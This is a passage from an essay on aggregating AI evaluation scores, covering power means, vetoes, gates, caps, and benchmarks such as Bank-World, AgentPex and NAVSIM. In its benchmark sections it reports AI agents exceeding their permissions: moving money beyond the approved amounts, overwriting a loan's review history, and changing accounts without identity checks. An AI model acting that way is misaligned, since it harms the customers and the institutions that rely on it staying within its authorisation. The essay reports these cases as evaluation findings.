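A severe failure also lowers the average less when there are more attributes. If a system scores 0.05 on one attribute and perfectly on the rest, its geometric mean is 0.47 with four attributes and 0.86 with twenty. Its harmonic mean rises from 0.17 to 0.51. A developer could therefore reduce the effect of a bad result under any of these rules by adding more tests of things the system already does well.

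A very high arithmetic mean rules out a very low score. If n equally weighted attributes, each scored from 0 to 1, average m, the lowest score is at least 1 − n(1 − m). With ten attributes, an average of 95% means that no score is below 50%, but an average of 90% allows one score to be zero.

### Masking under any set of weights

In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) proves that giving safety a larger weight in an arithmetic mean cannot fully solve the problem. The paper is about software that reads invoices and bank statements. Evaluators often score such software by the share of characters it gets wrong, so reading 1,250.00 as 12,500.00 may count no more than a few typos in a paragraph.

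Lonkar's proposition is that, under any weighted average of two or more attributes with positive weights, one system can have a higher average than another that is better on the critical attribute. To prove this, let w be the weight of the critical attribute. Give the first system 0 on that attribute and 1 on every other, so that its average is 1 − w. Give the second system the same score b on every attribute, where b is above 0 but below 1 − w. The second system's average is b, which is lower than the first's, although it scores higher on the critical attribute.

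If safety has a weight of 25%, the first system scores 0.75 and beats every uniform system with a lower score. If the weight is 90%, it scores 0.10 and beats only very poor uniform systems. A larger safety weight makes it less common for strengths to mask the failure, but doesn't rule it out.

The proposition doesn't show how often real systems come in such pairs. Lonkar also cautions that composite scores are still useful for ranking systems that have already passed a separate check for critical errors.

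The proof does not cover the geometric mean, which is zero whenever any score is zero, but a similar argument does. If the first system has a small positive score s on the critical attribute and 1 elsewhere, its power mean is higher than s for every finite p. A second system that scores b on everything, with b between s and that mean, is again better on the critical attribute but has the lower mean, a result that only the minimum avoids.

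### The dispute over the AGI score

Critics raised the same problem with the AGI score that Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2025. The score is the sum of results in ten equally weighted cognitive domains, and GPT-5 received 57%. The paper compares intelligence to an engine limited by its weakest components, but in a plain sum, a weak domain doesn't limit what the others contribute. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable.

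Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system could earn 9 of the 100 points for processing speed even if it could not retain anything between sessions, and doubts that such a system is generally intelligent. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues more broadly against letting abilities compensate for one another. In people, limits on working memory or processing speed can constrain reasoning and learning, and people who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others. In engineered systems, the weakest part often limits the whole.

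This evidence supports some penalty for weakness but does not determine how large it should be. People's abilities rise and fall together, but this does not show what happens in a system whose abilities do not. Strengths can also make up for some weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues mention very long inputs that stand in for lasting memory and search tools that stand in for reliable recall. They call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they give a brittle illusion of generality, but a workaround may be all the user needs for a short task.

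Fourati avoids picking one exponent by averaging the power mean over all exponents from −1 to 1:

score = ½ ∫ M_p dp, from p = −1 to p = 1.

| Exponent | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (arithmetic) | 27% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| 0 (geometric) | 0% | 16% |
| −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| −1 (harmonic) | 0% | 0% |
| Average over the range | 7% | 24% |

Hendrycks and colleagues now give GPT-5 a total of 57%, one point lower than the 58% figure. On the averaged measure, GPT-5 falls from more than halfway to AGI to less than a quarter of the way.

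The range of exponents is also a choice. GPT-5's power mean is practically zero for every exponent below −0.5, so starting the range at −3 instead of −1 would halve its score to about 12%. Fourati argues that exponents below −1 are too harsh to be useful, which is sensible but does not establish −1 as the right starting point.

As outside support, Fourati points out that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract visual puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak evidence because the percentage of puzzles solved and the percentage of human abilities are different quantities that need not agree. The puzzle scores were also rising quickly, with Google's Gemini 3 Pro scoring 31.1% in figures that Fourati reproduces from late 2025.

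The AGI scores above are for GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025), so they are out of date as a guide to current systems. In August 2026 the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only those two models, so there is no official total for a newer one. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) gives Khoja's estimate of a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028. Such a model would have to score above 50% in every domain, so the dispute matters most for models with intermediate scores.

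Choosing a different mean can also change which model ranks higher. Fourati lists results for several late-2025 models on 17 benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 has a higher arithmetic mean than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (58.2% against 56.5%) but a lower geometric mean (39.7% against 42.3%). The reversal comes from one benchmark, ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can understand what is on a computer screen. GPT-5.1 scored 3.5% on it, and Claude scored 36.2%.

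That reversal is useful for a buyer who needs a model to operate a computer. But the geometric mean is just as sensitive to differences that hardly matter. On MathArena Apex, a set of very hard competition problems, GPT-5.1 scored 1.0% and Claude 1.6%. Both nearly always failed. But because only the ratio of the scores counts, this difference affects the comparison as much as one between 50% and 80% would.

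### What to do with a zero

GPT-5 scored 0 for long-term memory storage, so its geometric mean would also be 0, regardless of its other nine scores. To prevent this, Fourati replaces every zero with a floor of 10⁻⁶, which he describes as a minimal detectable competence. The result then depends heavily on the floor. The next table uses the current domain scores (90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30 percent), converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

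| Floor | Geometric mean | Average over exponents −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹² | 4% | 22% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 15% | 23% |
| 10⁻² | 39% | 36% |

The same test results can therefore give a geometric mean of 4% or 39%. Averaging over exponents helps a lot when the floor is tiny, but a floor of one percentage point still raises the result by half.

The scale of the scores also affects the result. Fourati defines scores on a scale from 0 to 100, but the published 16% fits a scale from 0 to 1. The same floor on a scale from 0 to 100 would give about 10%. Without a floor, the geometric mean doesn't have this problem, because multiplying every score by 100 multiplies the mean by 100.

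The floor also means that the first trace of an ability can raise the geometric mean more than a much larger improvement later. If GPT-5's memory score rose from 0% to 1% and nothing else changed, its geometric mean would rise from 15% to 39%. A further improvement in memory from 1% to 30%, which a user would be far more likely to notice, would raise the geometric mean only to 54%. The arithmetic mean would rise by 0.1 points in the first step and 2.9 in the second.

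A defensible floor would be based on the precision of the test. If a system fails all of 100 questions, its true success rate could easily be 1%, so the test doesn't justify a floor of one in a million. An evaluator who uses the geometric mean should at least state the floor and show the results for several other floors.

Whether a severe failure shows up as a zero depends on how finely the evaluator divides the abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues split memory retrieval into fluency, worth 6 points, and avoiding hallucinations, worth 4. GPT-5 got 4 for fluency and 0 for avoiding hallucinations, so it scored 40% for the domain. A geometric mean of the ten domains uses only the 40%, so it doesn't reflect the zero that matters to a law firm worried about invented citations.

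Using the geometric mean inside each domain would expose such failures, but it would also make the scores very low. Fourati reports that GPT-5's 70% for on-the-spot reasoning falls to 19% if the five parts keep their weights and to about 5% if they are weighted equally. The drop is mainly due to a zero for adaptation, a part worth 1 point in 100 that tests the ability to work out an unstated rule from feedback.

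Publishing a profile of separate scores does not stop strengths from offsetting a severe failure, because each score can itself combine several tasks. Burnell and colleagues' 2026 framework keeps its ten faculties separate but still needs one score for each. They say the simplest approach would be to aggregate the results of the tasks within a faculty, and suggest that a statistical model of the system's abilities might be more informative. Evaluators therefore have to look for severe failures in the results of individual tasks, whether or not the faculty scores are later combined.

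### The Human Development Index

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has dealt with these choices for much longer. Its Human Development Index combines life expectancy, education and income per head into one score for each country. The index used an arithmetic mean from 1990 until 2010, when it switched to a geometric mean.

UNDP's *Technical note 1. Calculating the Human Development Index* explains that switching from an arithmetic to a geometric mean addressed one of the most serious criticisms of the old index, that it treated the three dimensions as perfect substitutes. Under the old formula, a given drop in a country's health index lowered its overall score by the same amount whether the health index was already low or high. Under the new one, the same improvement raises the score more in a dimension where the country's index is low. China's 2010 indices were 0.847 for life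 expectancy, 0.589 for education and 0.584 for income. Their geometric mean is 0.663, and their arithmetic mean is 0.673. According to UNDP, scores fell most in countries with uneven development, while the effect on ranks was moderate.

Some early criticism was about which countries lost points. *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), from New York University's Development Research Institute (NYU DRI), agrees that perfect substitution was a dubious feature but objects that the new formula sharply lowered the scores of many countries in Sub-Saharan Africa. NYU DRI's *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*, which defends the index, replies that people should judge the method by its principles, not by whether they like its conclusions.

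A more damaging objection concerns the trade-offs the formula implies. In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, Ravallion (2011) calculated how much extra income would keep a country's score unchanged if life expectancy fell by one year. In Zimbabwe, then the poorest country in the index, it was 51 cents per person per year. In the richest countries it was about $9,000. A policy that cut life expectancy in Zimbabwe by a year and raised annual income by 52 cents per person would have counted as an improvement in human development. The switch to the geometric mean lowered the implied value of a year of life in all but eight of 169 countries.

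The cause is the same ratio that makes a loss in A's safety so hard to offset. Zimbabwe's income was barely above $163, the minimum that UNDP used as the zero of the income scale, so its income index was close to zero and tiny gains in income had enormous weight. UNDP acknowledged that the minimum values affect comparisons between countries. It set them at subsistence levels or natural zeros.

Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, objects that a gain in life expectancy now raises the score of a rich, educated country more than that of a poor, less educated one. Under the old formula, the same gain raised every country's score by the same amount.

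A geometric mean is most sensitive to the lowest-scoring attribute, which may not be the one that matters most. Suppose an AI system scores 0.95 for safety and 0.05 for coding. If its coding score rose to 0.06, its safety score could fall to about 0.79 without lowering the geometric mean. An evaluator who adopted this rule to guard against severe safety failures would therefore accept a large loss of safety in return for a trivial gain in coding.

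An index with more sensible tradeoffs between its components can still produce less sensible rankings. In *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012), Ravallion proposed an alternative index. *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution*, an article in the Review of Income and Wealth, finds that indices of this kind have clearly more sensible tradeoffs, but that the Human Development Index gives more sensible rankings. It therefore makes sense to check both the rankings an aggregation rule produces and the tradeoffs it allows.

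In the Gender Inequality Index, which UNDP introduced the same year, it recorded parliaments with no women as having 0.1% women. It explained that a geometric mean cannot include zeros and that women in those countries do have some political influence. Recording 1% instead would have raised the part of the index that measures women's position by about 47% in each of those countries.

### Subtracting a penalty for imbalance

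The Italian statisticians Matteo Mazziotta and Adriano Pareto took a different approach to uneven profiles. They keep the arithmetic mean and subtract a penalty that grows with the spread of the scores:

penalised score = mean − variance / mean.

Their index first rescales every attribute to have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10 across the cases compared. This example skips that step and applies the penalty directly to the 0-to-1 scores. A loses 0.209 and ends with 0.516, C loses 0.018 and ends with 0.720, and B loses nothing and stays at 0.650. The order is C, B, A, as with the geometric mean, and scores of zero do not need a floor.

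The penalty applies to unevenness in either direction, so an unusual strength can lower a system's total. A system that scores 0.1 on all four attributes gets a total of 0.10. If one of those scores rises to 0.9, the total drops to −0.10, and if it rises to 1, the total drops to −0.14. Mazziotta and Pareto's rescaling makes this unlikely, because a typical spread of 10 is small compared with a mean of 100. With power means, a better score on one attribute never lowers the total.

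## What do minimums, vetoes and pass marks do that averages cannot?

Under almost any average, whatever the weights, strong capabilities can offset at least part of a severe safety failure. Non-compensatory rules prevent this because once a score is low enough, or far enough behind a rival's, high scores elsewhere cannot offset it.

### Minimums, pass marks and strict priority

The simplest non-compensatory rule scores a system by its weakest attribute:

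score = min(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ).

Taking the minimum is the limiting case of the power means, and B wins under it. According to *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026), the ML Test Score, a 2017 checklist of 28 tests for machine learning systems, takes the minimum over four sections so that no team can neglect any of them. The minimum depends only on the weakest score, so a system with B's safety score and perfect capabilities would only tie with B. The scores must also share a common scale, because otherwise we can't tell whether 0.55 for safety is worse than 0.60 for coding.

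A pass mark on every attribute, also called a conjunctive rule, needs no common scale. A system passes if

s₁ ≥ t₁, s₂ ≥ t₂, … and sₙ ≥ tₙ.

With pass marks, each attribute keeps its own units, so a buyer can require working code in 70% of tasks and at most one invented citation per 1,000. An evaluator can also renumber the levels of harm without changing which systems pass, as long as the evaluator keeps the levels in the same order and renumbers the pass mark to match. If the pass mark is 0.5 on every attribute, B and C pass and A fails. At 0.6 only B passes, and at 0.7 none does. Pass marks do not rank the systems that pass.

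A lexicographic order ranks systems by one attribute and uses the next only to break ties, the way a dictionary sorts words letter by letter. If safety comes first, the order is B, C, A. Exact ties are rare when scores have decimals, so the other attributes hardly ever matter. A system with 0.651 for safety and near-zero capability scores would rank above B.

Treating close scores as ties can produce cycles. Suppose safety scores within 0.1 of each other count as equal, and coding breaks the tie. Three systems have safety scores of 0.50, 0.58 and 0.66 and coding scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The first beats the second and the second beats the third on coding, but the third beats the first on safety.

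### Vetoes in the ELECTRE methods

The French researcher Bernard Roy developed the ELECTRE methods in the late 1960s, after methods based on adding up scores had run into difficulties on practical problems. They compare options in pairs. In the oldest version, which Bouyssou describes in *Outranking Methods*, x "outranks" y, meaning that there is enough reason to call x at least as good, if two conditions hold:

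- **Concordance.** The attributes on which x is at least as good as y carry at least a set share of the total weight.
- **Non-discordance.** On no attribute does y lead x by more than that attribute's veto threshold.

The weights here are numbers of votes, not exchange rates, so changing an attribute's units does not affect them.

Suppose the four attributes have equal weights, the required majority is 70%, and safety has a veto threshold of 0.3. A beats both B and C on three attributes, which gives it 75% of the votes. But it trails B by 0.60 and C by 0.50 on safety, so the veto prevents it from outranking either. C trails B by only 0.10 on safety, so the veto does not apply and C outranks B. Neither B nor C outranks A, because each beats it only on safety, which carries 25% of the votes.

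This version of ELECTRE then shortlists systems that don't outrank one another, and each system left off is outranked by at least one on the list. The shortlist here is A and C. The veto stopped A from outranking any other system but did not eliminate it, which may surprise a buyer who added the veto to exclude A.

To exclude A, the buyer has to compare it with a fixed standard instead of a rival, as the sorting versions of ELECTRE do. *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model* (2026) describes one such method, which multiplies the share of votes by a second factor that shrinks as opposition on any attribute grows. A system meets the standard if the product exceeds a threshold, usually between 0.5 and 1.

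If the standard is 0.6 on every attribute, A again has 75% of the votes but falls 0.55 short on safety, well past the veto threshold, so its product is zero. C falls only 0.05 short on safety. If C loses its safety vote but the shortfall is too small to count as strong opposition, its product is 0.75, which meets a threshold of 0.7. A plain pass mark of 0.6 on every attribute would fail both A and C.

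*ELECTRE Methods* (Figueira, Greco and colleagues, 2010) compares two options on four criteria scored out of 10. The first scores 9.5, 9.5, 8.1 and 5.4, and the second scores 8.3, 8.3, 7.3 and 8.5. The first has the higher average (8.125 against 8.100). With a veto threshold of 3, however, the first option cannot outrank the second, because it trails by 3.1 on the last criterion. Raising the second option's 7.3 to 7.5 would reverse the order of the averages but leave the ELECTRE result unchanged, because differences of less than 1 count as ties in this example.

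Bouyssou suggests a thought experiment for deciding whether an attribute needs a veto. One option has one of the worst scores on that attribute but is better on everything else, while a second option has one of the best scores on it. If the decision maker would still accept the first option as at least as good as the second, the attribute needs no veto. Otherwise, the decision maker narrows the gap between the two scores until the first option becomes acceptable, then sets the veto threshold slightly above that gap.

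ELECTRE doesn't produce scores, so Figueira and colleagues advise people who need a score for each option to use another method. It can also leave two options incomparable. In all but its sorting versions, adding an option can reverse the order of two others, as under the Borda rule.

### Gates and caps

A gate keeps the average but multiplies it by zero if the system fails a requirement:

score = G × average, where G is 1 if the system passes every gate and 0 otherwise.

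With a gate that requires a safety score of at least 0.5, A gets 0, B gets 0.650 and C gets 0.738, so C wins. If the gate requires 0.6, C also gets 0 and B wins.

*Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, uses this kind of gate in a task about programming a cutting machine. If the tool collides with something or gouges the part in simulation, the score is 0, however close the finished shape is to the target. Otherwise, the share of the surface within 0.3 mm of the target counts for 70% of the score and the share within 2 mm for 30%. The driving benchmark NAVSIM also multiplies an average by gates.

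A cap limits the average to the lowest score on any critical attribute:

score = min(lowest critical score, weighted average).

If safety is the only critical attribute, A gets 0.05, B gets 0.65 and C gets 0.55. Unlike a gate, a cap rewards safety improvements at every level. If A's safety rose from 0.05 to 0.30, its capped score would rise to 0.30, while its gated score would stay at 0. But extra coding skill would not raise C's capped score until its safety score exceeded its average.

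| Rule | Setting | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | None needed | 0.05 | **0.65** | 0.55 |
| Pass mark | 0.5 on every attribute | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Lexicographic order | Safety first | Third | **First** | Second |
| ELECTRE, in pairs | Majority 70%, safety veto 0.3 | Shortlisted | Outranked by C | Shortlisted |
| ELECTRE, against a standard | Standard 0.6, safety veto 0.3 | Fails | Passes | Passes |
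| Gated average | Safety at least 0.5 | 0 | 0.650 | **0.738** |
| Capped average | Safety critical | 0.05 | **0.65** | 0.55 |

### When an average already works as a veto

A weighted average with a high enough pass mark can work as a veto without any special rule. Suppose the weights add up to 1 and the scores run from 0 to 1. If a system scores zero on attribute i, its average is highest when it scores 1 on everything else, and that average is 1 − wᵢ. So a zero on attribute i always fails the system if, and only if,

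1 − wᵢ < pass mark.

With ten equally weighted attributes, the pass mark has to be above 0.9 for each attribute to have a veto. With a pass mark of 0.7, an attribute needs a weight of more than 30% to have a veto. At most three attributes can have one, because four such weights would add up to more than 100%.

If the failing score is s instead of zero, the best possible average is 1 − wᵢ(1 − s). With four equal weights and A's safety score of 0.05, this is about 0.76. A pass mark above that would reject any system as unsafe as A, but it would also reject B and C, whose averages are 0.650 and 0.738. A pass mark of 0.73 happens to reject A and accept C, but A could pass by raising its three capability scores from 0.95 to 0.97, without becoming any safer.

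### AgentPex's capped average

*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes AgentPex, a tool the three built that uses language models to extract rules from an AI agent's instructions and check a record of the agent's work against them. Seven checks each produce a score from 0 to 100. Critical checks have a weight of 3, important ones 2 and low-priority ones 1. The final score is the weighted average, capped at the lowest critical score.

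Suppose two checks are critical, two are important and three are low-priority. If one critical check gives 20 and all the others give 100, the weighted average is about 82, but the final score is 20.

In one test, a customer asked an airline agent to cancel duplicate bookings. The agent cancelled the right two flights, so the benchmark that supplied the task, which scores only outcomes, gave it full marks. AgentPex gave it 85. The agent had skipped a required check that the cancellations had gone through, but the cap came from a score of 85 for four minor faults of style, such as telling the customer that the itinerary now made more sense. AgentPex puts rules about style in the same critical category as rules about getting the customer's confirmation. A cap therefore depends on classifying critical rules well, because a broad category can let a trivial fault set the score.

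Sharma and colleagues applied AgentPex to 424 records from three older models. OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest average score, 62.9, followed by GPT-4.1 with 62.6 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 57.6. But o4-mini was also the only model that changed accounts without the required check of the customer's identity, which it did seven times. The cap applies within each record, so averaging across records can hide the failure again. On following the correct order of steps, o4-mini scored 80.6 and GPT-4.1 scored 63.7, yet their final scores differed by only 0.3 points.

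Sharma and colleagues also warn that one mistake can count several times. A language model may classify the instruction not to write to the customer and use a tool in the same message as a rule about output, a rule about order, or both. Only output rules are always critical, so the effect of a breach can depend on how the model classified the rule.

### Mandatory requirements in Bank-World

Rupawalla (2026), in *Bank-World*, tested four models on 50 simulated banking tasks, with eight attempts per model at each task. Half the tasks begin with a single assignment, and the other half involve a conversation with a simulated bank employee. The score for a single-assignment task is

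score = G × (weight of the criteria passed / total weight),

where G is 0 if the agent fails any mandatory requirement. In the other tasks, half of the bracket comes from automatic checks of what the agent did. In every single-assignment task, both the main decision and the required actions are mandatory.

In 173 of 800 attempts at these tasks, the agent made an acceptable main decision but did not complete the required actions. Those actions carry 14% to 20% of the weight, so such an attempt could have scored 0.80 or more without the gate, but scores 0 with it.

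Gates on completing the work also penalize agents that are safe only because they do nothing. Rupawalla calculated what an agent could score by taking no action. In 45 of the 50 tasks, a gate reduces the score to 0. In the other five, the scoring formula alone would allow a score between 0.67 and 0.90, although no judge graded such an attempt.

Failing a criterion that has no gate can have little effect on the score. In the single-assignment tasks, "conduct", which includes preserving records and making only permitted changes, carries 3% to 7% of the weight and is never mandatory. In one task, Google's Gemini 4 Argon overwrote part of a loan's review history in seven of eight attempts, and each of those seven still scored 0.93.

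Rupawalla also reports how often each model got full marks. A full-marks rule is a pass mark of 1, so it gives every criterion a veto, however small its weight. The full-marks rate and the average score can rank models differently. In the conversational tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol got full marks more often than Gemini (42.5% against 36.5%) but had a lower average score (0.439 against 0.510). Sol had 112 zeros and 3 partial scores, while Gemini had 96 zeros and 31 partial scores. The differences between models on these tasks were within the margin of error.

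### Cliffs at the threshold

Of the 1,600 attempts in Bank-World, 812 scored zero, 658 got full marks and only 130 fell in between. With a gate, a tiny difference near the threshold can decide the whole score, and differences below the threshold don't count, however large they are.

Rupawalla found 41 attempts in which an agent made a payment or waived a fee without matching approval, and all of them scored zero, regardless of the size of the mismatch. In one, Gemini transferred $51,800 when it had approval for only $43,650, a difference of $8,150. In five others, Sol made the correct loan payment of $33,953.34, but its approval was for $33,973.81, a difference of $20.47.

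A zero can also reflect either a harmful defect or a missing capability. In another task, Sol correctly held a payment for review but scored zero because its report left out required details. A buyer who sees only the score cannot tell whether an agent moves money without permission or writes incomplete reports.

A gated score does not reflect improvements below the gate. If A's safety score rose from 0.05 to 0.49, its gated score would still be 0, although it might be doing far less harm. This matters most when developers train a system on a gated score, because the system gets no signal that it is improving.

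### False alarms

Every extra gate is another chance to reject a sound system by mistake. Suppose each of ten gates wrongly fails 2% of sound systems, and the mistakes are independent. The chance that a sound system passes all ten is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, so the gates together reject about 18% of sound systems. With 40 gates, they would reject about 55%. To keep the combined rate at 2% with ten gates, each could wrongly fail only about 0.2% of sound systems.

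An error rate of this size is plausible when AI judges do the grading. Rupawalla had Claude Opus 5.5 grade the same 64 attempts twice, and it gave the same verdict on 98.0% of the criteria. The differing verdicts changed the final score in only 2 of the 64 attempts. This test measures consistency, not how often the judge wrongly fails good work. Mistakes compound less than the independent calculation suggests if only some criteria are mandatory and several tend to fail together.

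An evaluator can reduce false alarms by failing a system only if it fails the same gate twice. If the two tests are independent, a 2% false-alarm rate falls to 0.04%, and ten gates reject only 0.4% of sound systems. But a gate that catches 90% of dangerous systems in one test would catch only 81% in two. For a severe failure, the extra misses probably outweigh the reduction in false alarms unless the second test is more thorough than the first.

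Sharma and colleagues expect that developers who are warned about every small style fault as well as serious security breaches will soon suffer from alert fatigue. This is an argument for using vetoes for only a few attributes.

### Does any failure deserve an absolute veto?

Some people think a severe failure should rule out a system whatever its benefits. Expected-utility theorists in the tradition of Keeney and Raiffa would instead give the failure a very large but finite loss, multiply that loss by the failure's probability, and compare the result with the benefits.

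Critics of strict priority mainly argue that it lets a trivial difference in safety outweigh any benefit. Suppose one medical system helps thousands of patients and another helps nobody, but the second system's chance of making a fatal error is lower by one in a billion. A hospital that always put safety first would have to choose the second. Most people do not follow such a rule, since they accept a tiny risk of death whenever they drive to a shop.

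Finite losses can still lead to strict standards. Lonkar derives a rule for when a person should check a value that software has read from a financial document. Let q be the probability that the software is right, L the loss from an error, c the cost of a check, and r the probability that the value is still wrong after the check. Checking has the lower expected loss if

q < 1 − r − c/L.

Suppose a check costs $5 and leaves 1% of values wrong. If an error costs $100, a person should check any value that is less than 94% certain. If an error costs $10,000, the limit rises to 98.95%. The limit never exceeds 99%, however large the loss, because above 99% the software is wrong less often than the checked values are. For values above 99%, a ban on skipping the check would cause more errors than it prevented.

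Defenders of vetoes reply that some failures are wrongs that benefits cannot make up for. The people a system helps are often not the people it harms, and helping a thousand users does not compensate the one whose medical records it published. The law may also forbid such a trade. For example, a lender whose system rejects applicants because of their race cannot excuse this by pointing to the system's accuracy.

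One of Rupawalla's tasks treats permission this way. A customer wants to keep some of the proceeds of a sale for payroll but hasn't said how much. An agent that guesses the right amount, $6,000, and moves the money before getting the instruction still fails a mandatory requirement. An expected-utility theorist could count acting without permission as a loss in its own right, but would have to assign that loss a number.

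The defenders' other argument is that estimates of extreme losses are too unreliable to use. Suppose a system is worth $50,000 a year to a company but might cause a $1 billion disaster. If the yearly chance of disaster is one in a million, the expected loss is $1,000 a year and the system is well worth having. If the chance is one in 10,000, the expected loss is $100,000 a year and it isn't. Ordinary testing is unlikely to distinguish these two probabilities. Lonkar advises using monetary estimates only where there is evidence for them, and otherwise reporting how severe the errors are and how often they occur.

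The two sides are closer in practice than in theory. No test can show that a system's risk is zero, so a workable veto has to tolerate some rate of failure, and each of Lonkar's gates has a maximum tolerable error rate. If benefits have an upper limit, a large enough finite loss has the same effect as a veto. In the single-assignment tasks, Rupawalla's program subtracts 1 point for each failed mandatory requirement and raises any negative result to 0. No attempt can earn more than 1 point, so a single failure always brings the score to 0, just as a gate would.

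People still disagree about whether the tolerated failure rate should rise when the benefits are larger. A diagnostic system might be worth using in a region without doctors even if it makes mistakes that would rule it out in a well-staffed hospital. Expected-utility theorists would adjust the limit, while a strict defender of vetoes would keep it fixed. Adjusting it seems reasonable when evaluators can estimate both the harm and the benefits, and the people who risk the harm also receive the benefits. A fixed limit is easier to defend when the estimates are guesswork or when the failure breaks a law.

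### Vetoes first, then a composite score

A common compromise, which Lonkar also recommends, has two stages. Vetoes decide which systems are admissible, and a composite score ranks those that remain.

If the only veto is a safety score below 0.5, A drops out. C then beats B under the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means, so the choice between those averages no longer matters. The choice of limit matters more, because C wins with any limit up to 0.55, B wins with limits above 0.55 and up to 0.65, and no system passes above 0.65. An evaluator can publish these ranges so that buyers can see which system wins at their own limit.

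Naik and colleagues found the same pattern in AgentStripes, their scheme for grading how well developers have engineered an AI agent. It rates 40 capabilities, combines the ratings into a weighted score, and sets minimum requirements for each of eight levels. When they applied it to 30 public agents, the level thresholds determined the results, not the weights. Evaluators who adopt a two-stage rule should therefore put more work into justifying the limits than tuning the weights.

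Lonkar requires evaluators to fix the limits before they see any test results and forbids relaxing them afterwards. If no system meets the limits, none qualifies for unsupervised use, though one may still be useful with a person checking its work.

The second stage still lets high scores offset low ones that are above the limit. A system with 0.50 for safety and 0.95 for each capability would beat C, with an average of 0.838 against 0.738. A buyer who finds that unacceptable needs a higher limit or a second-stage average that penalizes low scores more heavily.

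The first stage can have more than two outcomes. Figueira and colleagues give an example with four categories: options that nobody should adopt, options that need significant changes, options that need slight changes, and options that anyone can adopt without reservation. Evaluators may also lack the evidence to apply a veto. Naik and colleagues could not determine the level of 12 of their 30 agents because the AI judges had not seen the necessary files. They reported those levels as undetermined instead of counting the missing evidence as a pass or a failure.

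## How should failures that are rare but severe be counted?

Almost every score in a profile is itself an average over many trials, so good results on ordinary trials can offset a severe failure on another. In one benchmark for self-driving cars, this happens even though every trial has its own veto.

### Crashes in the NAVSIM driving score

*NAVSIM* (2024) tests planners, the software that decides where a self-driving car goes, on about 12,000 moments from recorded drives. The planner sees the sensor data and commits to a path for the next four seconds. A simulator then works out what would have happened if the other road users had moved as they did in the recording. Each scene gets

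score = NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) / 12.

NC (no collisions) is 0 if the car causes a collision with a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 1 otherwise. DAC (drivable area compliance) is 0 if the car leaves the road. These two factors are gates because a 0 on either makes the scene's score 0, although hitting a static object only halves it. The bracket is a weighted average of progress along the route (EP), time to collision (TTC), which is 0 if the car ever comes too close to hitting something, and comfort (C). The benchmark averages the scores of all the scenes and usually reports the result as a percentage.

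Suppose a fast planner crashes in 2% of scenes and scores 0.95 in the rest, while a steady planner never crashes and always scores 0.92. The gate gives the fast planner zero in the scenes where it crashes but doesn't reduce its lead in the others. Its average is therefore 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.931, which is still higher than the steady planner's. The fast planner would stay ahead until it crashed in about 3.2% of scenes.

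Real planners now show the same pattern. *DriveZero* (2026), a technical report, gives Xiaomi's planner a total of 95.3 and describes this as surpassing the human driver's 94.8. Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration*, reached 95.1 with a planner trained partly on the benchmark's own scores, and 95.6 with more training data. The version that scored 95.1 averaged 99.2% on each of the two gates, where the human driver has 100%. That means it left the road in roughly 100 of the 12,000 scenes and caused a collision in about 100 to 200, depending on how many involved static objects. Its greater progress (92.9% against the human driver's 87.5%) more than made up for these failures in its total score.

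The comparison is unfair to the planners in one respect. The benchmark's developers removed every scene in which the human driver scored below 0.8, which guaranteed that the human's record would have no collisions. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether people crash less often than these planners. But it does show that a planner can get a higher total score than the human driver and still crash a hundred or more times.

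### Why the order of aggregation matters

NAVSIM applies its formula to each scene and then averages the results. *S2Planner* (2026) warns against applying the formula to a planner's average subscores instead, because the result can differ. Suppose a planner drives ten scenes, hits a vehicle in one, leaves the road in one, and gets full marks for everything else. It averages 0.9 on each of the two gates, so applying the formula to its averages gives 0.81. The correct total is 0.90 if both failures happened in the same scene, since only that scene scores 0, and 0.80 if they happened in different scenes.

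An evaluator could also count crashes across all scenes and apply the veto to the planner as a whole. With a limit of one crash per 100 scenes, the fast planner fails and the steady one passes. This reverses the result of applying the veto within each scene, although the crashes are the same.

The second version of NAVSIM changes the order of averaging and multiplying again. According to *FPD-Drive* (2026), NAVSIM's harder test has two stages, and the final score is the average score in one stage multiplied by the average in the other. A planner that averages 0.9 in one stage and 0.5 in the other gets 0.45, whereas a plain average would give it 0.70. This penalises a planner that does badly in a whole stage, but good scores within a stage can still mask crashes in the same stage.

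### Expected loss, tail averages and repeated attempts

Four other measures treat rare failures differently from a plain average of scores.

*Expected loss*, which expected-utility theorists prefer to an absolute veto, is the sum of each outcome's harm times its probability:

expected loss = p₁ℓ₁ + p₂ℓ₂ + … + pₙℓₙ.

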